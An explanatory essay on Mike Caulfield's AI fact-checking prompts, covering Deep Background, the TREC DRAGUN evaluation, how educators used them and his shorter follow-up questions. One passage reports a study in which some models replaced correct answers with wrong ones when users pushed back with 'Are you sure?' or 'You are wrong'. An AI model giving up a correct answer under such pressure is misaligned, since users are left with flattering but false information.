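If none of the 150 outputs Caulfield checked line by line had an invented link, that would be good evidence that invented links were rare on Claude, but not that they never occurred. Even if 2 percent of outputs had one, a run of 150 clean outputs would still happen about one time in twenty. This also assumes that his prompts resembled what other people would ask. He chose them himself and reran old ones as he revised the instructions, which is a sensible way to catch new faults but tends to produce a tool that does best on its maker's own examples.

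Caulfield's later research was more systematic. According to *Mike Caulfield /projects/*, between December 2025 and March 2026 he processed statements by nine models about more than 900 films and worked on automatic raters that could generate their own test sets. But that project is about getting better information on films from chatbots, and it doesn't give the missing error rate for Deep Background.

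### The nearest outside evidence

No outside group appears to have measured the accuracy of Caulfield's prompt. The closest test is a 2025 competition for systems that do a similar job, which did not include his prompt. It was part of TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe it in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*. The previous year's version was called the Lateral Reading track. The organizers' aim was much like Caulfield's. They wanted reports that help readers judge a news article for themselves, without a ruling of true or false.

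The organizers chose 30 articles from 2019 to 2021, most of them on controversial subjects. Each article had three assessors, who researched its trustworthiness on the open web, sometimes for hours. They then wrote the questions a reader should ask, with short answers, and one assessor merged the three lists. Essential questions were worth 4 points, useful ones 2 and background ones 1.

Each system had to write a report of up to 250 words on each article, using a fixed collection of web pages. The assessors compared the report with their list and gave full credit for each answer it covered and half credit for each it partly covered. For an article from the technology site The Verge, one question, about what The Verge is, was worth 4 points and had three short answers. A report that partly covered one answer and missed the other two earned a sixth of the 4 points, or 0.67. The final score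 was the share of possible points earned, from 0 to 1. A second score, calculated the same way, measured how often a report contradicted the assessors' answers.

Eight teams submitted 28 sets of reports. The organizers' own starter system, running on GPT-4.1, produced the best set, which scored 0.230. The reports rarely contradicted the assessors' answers, with a contradiction score of 0.013 for the best system and no higher than 0.025 for any other. In a separate task, systems only had to propose ten questions worth asking about each article. The commercial tool Perplexity Deep Research did best, with 0.354, and ChatGPT's equivalent scored 0.231. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems' main weakness was focus. The reports left out most of what the assessors thought a reader needed to know.

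Some of that gap comes from the rules, because 250 words is too few to fit every answer, and the systems had only an older collection of pages while the assessors had used the live web. The low contradiction scores are also limited evidence of accuracy, since a report that covers little has few chances to contradict anything. The lowest scores, 0.002, came from systems that often printed their own instructions instead of a report. Neither score measures whether the cited pages support the sentences that cite them, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 did very badly on this in Caulfield's test.

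Deep Background has no such word limit, searches the live web and lets a person steer, so it might well do better than 0.230. The competition is still a reason to test more widely for what reports leave out. Caulfield's rubric tested for omissions by giving points for three particular observations, but only for the ADHD claim. On another claim, a context report could have sound statements and working links but omit the fact that would have changed the reader's mind. The second round of searches should help with omissions, as it did with the snow, but nobody has measured how often.

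Someone could now test Deep Background fairly easily, because Zhang and colleagues have released the articles, the assessors' lists and an automatic judge that scores new reports against them. The judge's ranking of the competing systems was nearly the same as the human assessors' ranking. The test could run Deep Background on the same 30 articles, with and without "another round," and compare the results with those from the same model given no special instructions.

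## Reception and the move to shorter prompts

Caulfield does not know how many people used his long prompt. He told Panke that he cannot tell when someone copies and pastes it, and that he would like to measure use without becoming "a Facebook-like tracker." He sees only what people post on sites such as LinkedIn. Most of the public evidence comes from educators who already taught SIFT or followed his work. People who tried the prompt once and gave up rarely write about it, so the evidence mostly shows what keen users did with it.

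### How educators used it

Wesley Fryer, who teaches STEM and media literacy at a middle school in Charlotte, North Carolina, hosted an online session about the prompt on November 3, 2025. Media Education Lab's *Fact Checking with AI Superprompts* (2025) describes a plan to explain the theory, give demonstrations, and then have small groups run a claim through Deep Background. The reading list included an 11-minute video from Bonni Stachowiak's podcast, *Teaching in Higher Ed*, dated two days after Caulfield first released the prompt.

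By October, Stachowiak was regularly using Caulfield's custom GPTs, but she told him they made her nervous. She is delighted when students get something wrong, because it often means they are thinking. In one of her exercises, students record their screens while checking a story from *The Onion* about an Amazon worker who finished a shift of about 4,000 hours. Most have never heard of *The Onion*. They look it up and learn that it is satire, but many don't work out what this means for the story. If a chatbot gave them the finished answer, she wouldn't see that they had missed this step.

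Caulfield also told Panke about a workshop by Anna Mills, who works on rhetoric and AI. Mills used his prompt as a model for educators writing their own, and he said the workshop was well attended and well reviewed. Most prompts by educators had been a paragraph long, along the lines of "Imagine you're a sociologist." He was pleased to have encouraged teachers to go further, though he couldn't measure this influence either.

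Fryer's own use is the best documented. In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Fryer posted about the killings on Facebook, and a college classmate replied with more than ten claims about them and other officials. In *SIFT with WikiPedia and AI*, Fryer (2026) describes running the reply through Caulfield's prompt on the paid version of Claude, which produced seven and a half pages. He then typed one of the prompt's commands, "explain like I'm in high school," and published the simpler version unedited.

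That version labeled five claims "WRONG" and two "PARTIALLY TRUE." The classmate had written that Pretti, a nurse, pulled a gun and fired it. Claude answered that videos showed an agent taking the gun from Pretti's holster before other agents shot him. One of the partly true claims was about Senator Tim Kaine's son, whom police had arrested at a protest in 2017. Claude said that calling this "false flag ops" was a huge exaggeration.

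The prompt suits this job, because few people could research ten claims during a Facebook argument. However, the one-word verdicts that Caulfield had removed were back, now in capital letters. Fryer calls the results "helpful and eye opening" but doesn't describe checking them, and he published three days after Pretti's death, when the facts were still coming out. He also calls the prompt "Deep Research" and says that Caulfield's name for it is "SIFT for AI," which Caulfield was by then using for something much shorter.

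### Objections and Caulfield's replies

Stachowiak's nervousness is a mild form of the most common objection, that students will let the chatbot think for them. Caulfield concedes the risk of this cognitive offloading and compared it to relying on Google Maps, which lets people live somewhere for three years without learning how the streets connect. He thinks not knowing the streets is mostly fine, but that reasoning depends on facts people already know.

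Caulfield replies that a beginner could not have done the part the chatbot does. In a post on SIFT for AI, he discusses a scene in the 1927 film *Wings* that is often called the first gay kiss in mainstream cinema. When he asked a chatbot to read the scene as a historian would, it suggested that films allowed characters more open emotion at a deathbed, that soldiers in the First World War depended on physical closeness, and that silent actors had to exaggerate everything. Few students would think of these readings, but once they have them, they can look for evidence and argue about which fits. Caulfield expects that, with guidance, students will gradually learn to come up with such readings themselves. The chatbot's help would be scaffolding if they did, but he has no test results showing that they do.

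Other people reject chatbots because they asked one a question and got a wrong answer. In *Comparing the wrong things*, Caulfield objects that this compares the chatbot with a perfect answer. He would instead compare what a person learns using a chatbot with what a similar person learns using ordinary search, which also misleads people. When asked how that comparison would turn out, he answers, "I don't know!"

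Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in two online experiments. People using AI-based search finished faster, typed fewer queries and were more satisfied than people using traditional search. Their decisions were about as accurate when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In the second experiment, color-coded highlighting helped them notice errors. The highlighting result supports Caulfield's view that the design of the interaction matters. The study also supports the teachers' worries, because people were more satisfied with AI-based search even though it misled some of them.

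A more theoretical objection is that a chatbot makes everything up, including the parts that turn out to be true. Hidde de Vries, a web accessibility specialist, quotes the technology critic tante: "Everything an LLM generates is a hallucination, some might accidentally be true." Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, writes that hallucinating is "all they do," because the chatbot produces every sentence by predicting the next word. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* similarly argues that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. These critics were writing about chatbots in general, not about Caulfield's prompt.

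Caulfield responded to the general argument in June 2025 with "Why the 'Everything is Hallucination' Argument Makes Me Roll My Eyes," a post on his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*. He returned to it that September in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, agrees with him that people now use "hallucination" for any mistake, not only for made-up material. Caulfield thinks this has made the word nearly worthless.

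The critics are right about how the model produces its sentences, but a word that covers every correct answer as well as invented links and misread studies doesn't help users decide what to check.

Some people object to using AI at all because they think it undermines democracy. Caulfield told Panke that social media had already brought democracy to its fragile state, so he finds it odd when people make this argument on social media. He doesn't believe in "unilateral disarmament," meaning leaving a powerful tool to the people who use it for harm. He told Stachowiak that he feels "a moral imperative" to show people how to get context with AI, but that it is fine for another teacher to keep it out of the classroom. He shares many of the critics' complaints, such as that auto-generated stories are flooding fiction magazines. He stopped posting about this work on Bluesky, where people "aren't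 very fond of AI."

His reply is effective against the argument that bad people use AI. It is weaker against objections to AI's energy use or to companies training models on writers' work without permission, because using the tool well does not undo those harms.

Caulfield expected some people to see him as "shilling for AI." He discloses that he does occasional paid consulting for Google on information literacy, including search and AI. This is relevant because his later method relies mainly on a Google product.

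### From 3,500 words to one question

Caulfield turned to shorter prompts for practical reasons. Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* summarizes the keynote of November 12, 2025, in which he explained them. The long prompt worked best on paid accounts, and he realized that most people would not pay, even for something better, or start a chat by pasting in a prompt that had grown to 3,500 words. He wrote that month that the prompt used up a free account's whole allowance of reasoning tokens, the units in which companies measure a model's work, in about two minutes.

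Caulfield switched to Google's AI Mode, a search feature that answers in prose with links and needs no login. "Ubiquity of access eats perfection for breakfast," he told the Simmons audience. AI Mode users would not have his instructions, so he needed something they could remember, and he chose the follow-up question people ask after the chatbot's first answer.

Caulfield's main example, from September 7, 2025, is a picture that circulates as a photograph of Shirley Slade, a US pilot in the Second World War. AI Mode usually identified this as misinformation but occasionally treated the picture as real, because the same question can get different answers on different tries. The wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that were themselves wrong.

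Caulfield's follow-up asked for "the evidence for and against this being a real photo of Shirley Slade." The new answer began with the claim that there was compelling evidence on both sides and ended with the firm conclusion that the photo was fake. Willison compares this to telling a model to "think step by step," an older trick for getting it to write out its reasoning before its conclusion. SIFT Toolbox also puts the evidence before the verdict.

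Willison called the Slade case "a fantastic example," praising the post and its short questions rather than Deep Background. Another blogger, at kau.sh, saved the for-and-against question as a keyboard shortcut and soon reported "much better results."

In another post the same day, Caulfield raised the problem that someone who already knows the answer could keep asking until the chatbot gets it right. He answered that iteration doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, because the question is neutral and people can ask it every time, even when the first answer looks fine. He gave Stachowiak the example of someone who had supposedly voted for George Washington. AI Mode first accepted the story, but when asked for the evidence on each side, it found that this person had lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789.

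Photographs are harder to check than the Slade example suggests, because the picture in that example was a well-known piece of misinformation that other people had probably already written about. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) reports that none of the seven models tested on ten news photographs could consistently identify where the pictures came from. When NPR (2025) asked about images said to show the war between Israel and Iran, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one was not from that war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Asking a chatbot for evidence for and against a claim won't help much if nobody has published that evidence.

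### Which follow-ups work

Caulfield also tested follow-ups more systematically than in the Slade case. He first investigated a claim himself and listed the evidence a good answer must include, the evidence that would be nice to have, and the positions a reasonable person could take. He then compared the answers from different prompts with this list. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he reports more than a thousand tests, graded by an automatic rater he built.

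Caulfield found that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?" Questions about evidence worked best for his purposes. He thinks a second prompt helps partly because the model spends more time on the subject and has more context to work with. He gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the wording helps beyond the benefit of asking again. He told a reader that he had tested the follow-ups on claims, and that he only thinks they would work as well for open-ended questions.

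The follow-up "Are you sure?" was an exception. On September 9, 2025, Caulfield published what he called "a very minimal test" of it and concluded that it was a bad follow-up. He objects that it expresses doubt without giving the chatbot anything to look for. He has a similar objection to arguing with chatbots. If the chatbot changes its answer, the user may have just pressured it into agreeing, and if it doesn't, the user has learned little.

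A larger test suggests the damage depends on the model. Digital Journal reports that researchers asked four models 200 math and reasoning questions, then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and fixed some mistakes, while GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its first answer. The questions had a single correct answer, unlike many claims people find online, and newer models have since come out.

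Caulfield also follows up by asking the chatbot to defend its answer. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, he describes pasting in a store's current ad for a Blu-ray player. AI Mode wrongly said the ad was old. When he asked why, its defense was still wrong, but he learned from it that the player dated from 2017 and might not support Dolby Vision, a picture format he wanted. That gave him something to check before he bought it.

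### Get it in, track it down, follow up

At Simmons, Caulfield presented a method with three moves. "Get it in" means pasting in the claim and its context without trying to write a perfect prompt. "Track it down" means picking one piece of the response and clicking through to its original source. He calls a chatbot's answer an "information smoothie," easy to drink but with no sign of where the ingredients came from. "Follow up" means asking neutral questions about evidence or asking for the latest information. He suggests that students keep a file of follow-ups that work.

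He demonstrated the moves that month at Simmons and Trinity with an exercise called Chocolate Memory, based on a news story about research that seemed to show that chocolate improves memory. It goes like this:

1. Participants open a link that runs the first search in AI Mode. They don't read the answer, because its purpose is to get the chatbot oriented.
2. They click through to the study itself, which often takes two hops. They find that it is recent and in a journal, and that its highlights mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.
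3. They paste in a request for a table that matches evidence with rebuttals and rates the strength of the evidence. The request has a blank where they write the claim.
4. They compare their tables in pairs and discuss what to look into next.

Filling in the blank is harder than it sounds because a student might ask whether this study shows that chocolate improves recall, or whether eating chocolate improves memory in general, and the evidence for the two is different. One table listed the flavanols' bitter taste as a possible cause of some of the effect, which raises the question of whether sugar would spoil it. A long-term study of older adults looked promising, but the participants took supplements instead of eating chocolate. The last step at Simmons was to find out who had funded the study. When Caulfield asked the chatbot whether the chocolate industry had paid for it, it found the paper's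 conflict-of-interest statement and answered no.

Most people did the exercise on their phones. Caulfield says several faculty members asked how to get it into every general education class, though he admits that repeating this might seem arrogant.

The table of evidence and rebuttals is a short version of the long prompt's Toulmin analysis, and the follow-up serves much the same purpose as "another round." But Deep Background broke the claim into pieces and chose the evidence categories, while students using the shorter prompts word the claim and decide what to ask next. This gives them more practice, though a student who forgets to follow up gets only the first answer.

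### The 2026 draft

In March 2026 Caulfield drafted a revision of SIFT itself. The four moves became "Stop and get it in," "Investigate the evidence," "Find better sources" and "Track it down." The biggest change is that people no longer start with whoever shared the claim, because that person is now usually an influencer repeating someone else's reporting. He points to his team's study of Twitter over three days after the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. Posts from the six most-followed news organizations got 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter got 1.6 billion.

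Caulfield tried the evidence move on a post blaming the bowling chain Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely restated the post. When he asked for evidence on both sides, it added that casual play could bring in about $60,000 on one busy Saturday, while a league brought in roughly $50,000 in a year. Caulfield found this striking, but he noted that many of the citations were to Reddit and said he would want to find the figure's source before relying on it. When he skipped the first step and asked only about the evidence, the answer was better suited to someone deciding whether to go bowling that night.

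In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield searches for whether vitamin K helps eczema, then asks for a table of opinions from reputable medical associations and eczema experts before clicking on any sources. This makes a user less likely to land on a skin-cream seller's blog and mistake it for medical advice.

A science educator who read the draft worried about moving source-checking later, because scientific evidence is often too difficult for students and checking the source had given them a way in. Caulfield replied that students would now ask the chatbot for good sources instead of weeding out bad ones, and that they could use the moves after the first in any order. He conceded that the source lessons had been the easiest and had built confidence. A community college English teacher, who had already built a lesson on his November post, asked whether she was overthinking by still wanting to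 check every source.

Caulfield has not made the revision official, and he wrote that he wished he had the resources to test it in classrooms. Deep Background is still on his project list, which includes work as recent as April 2026.
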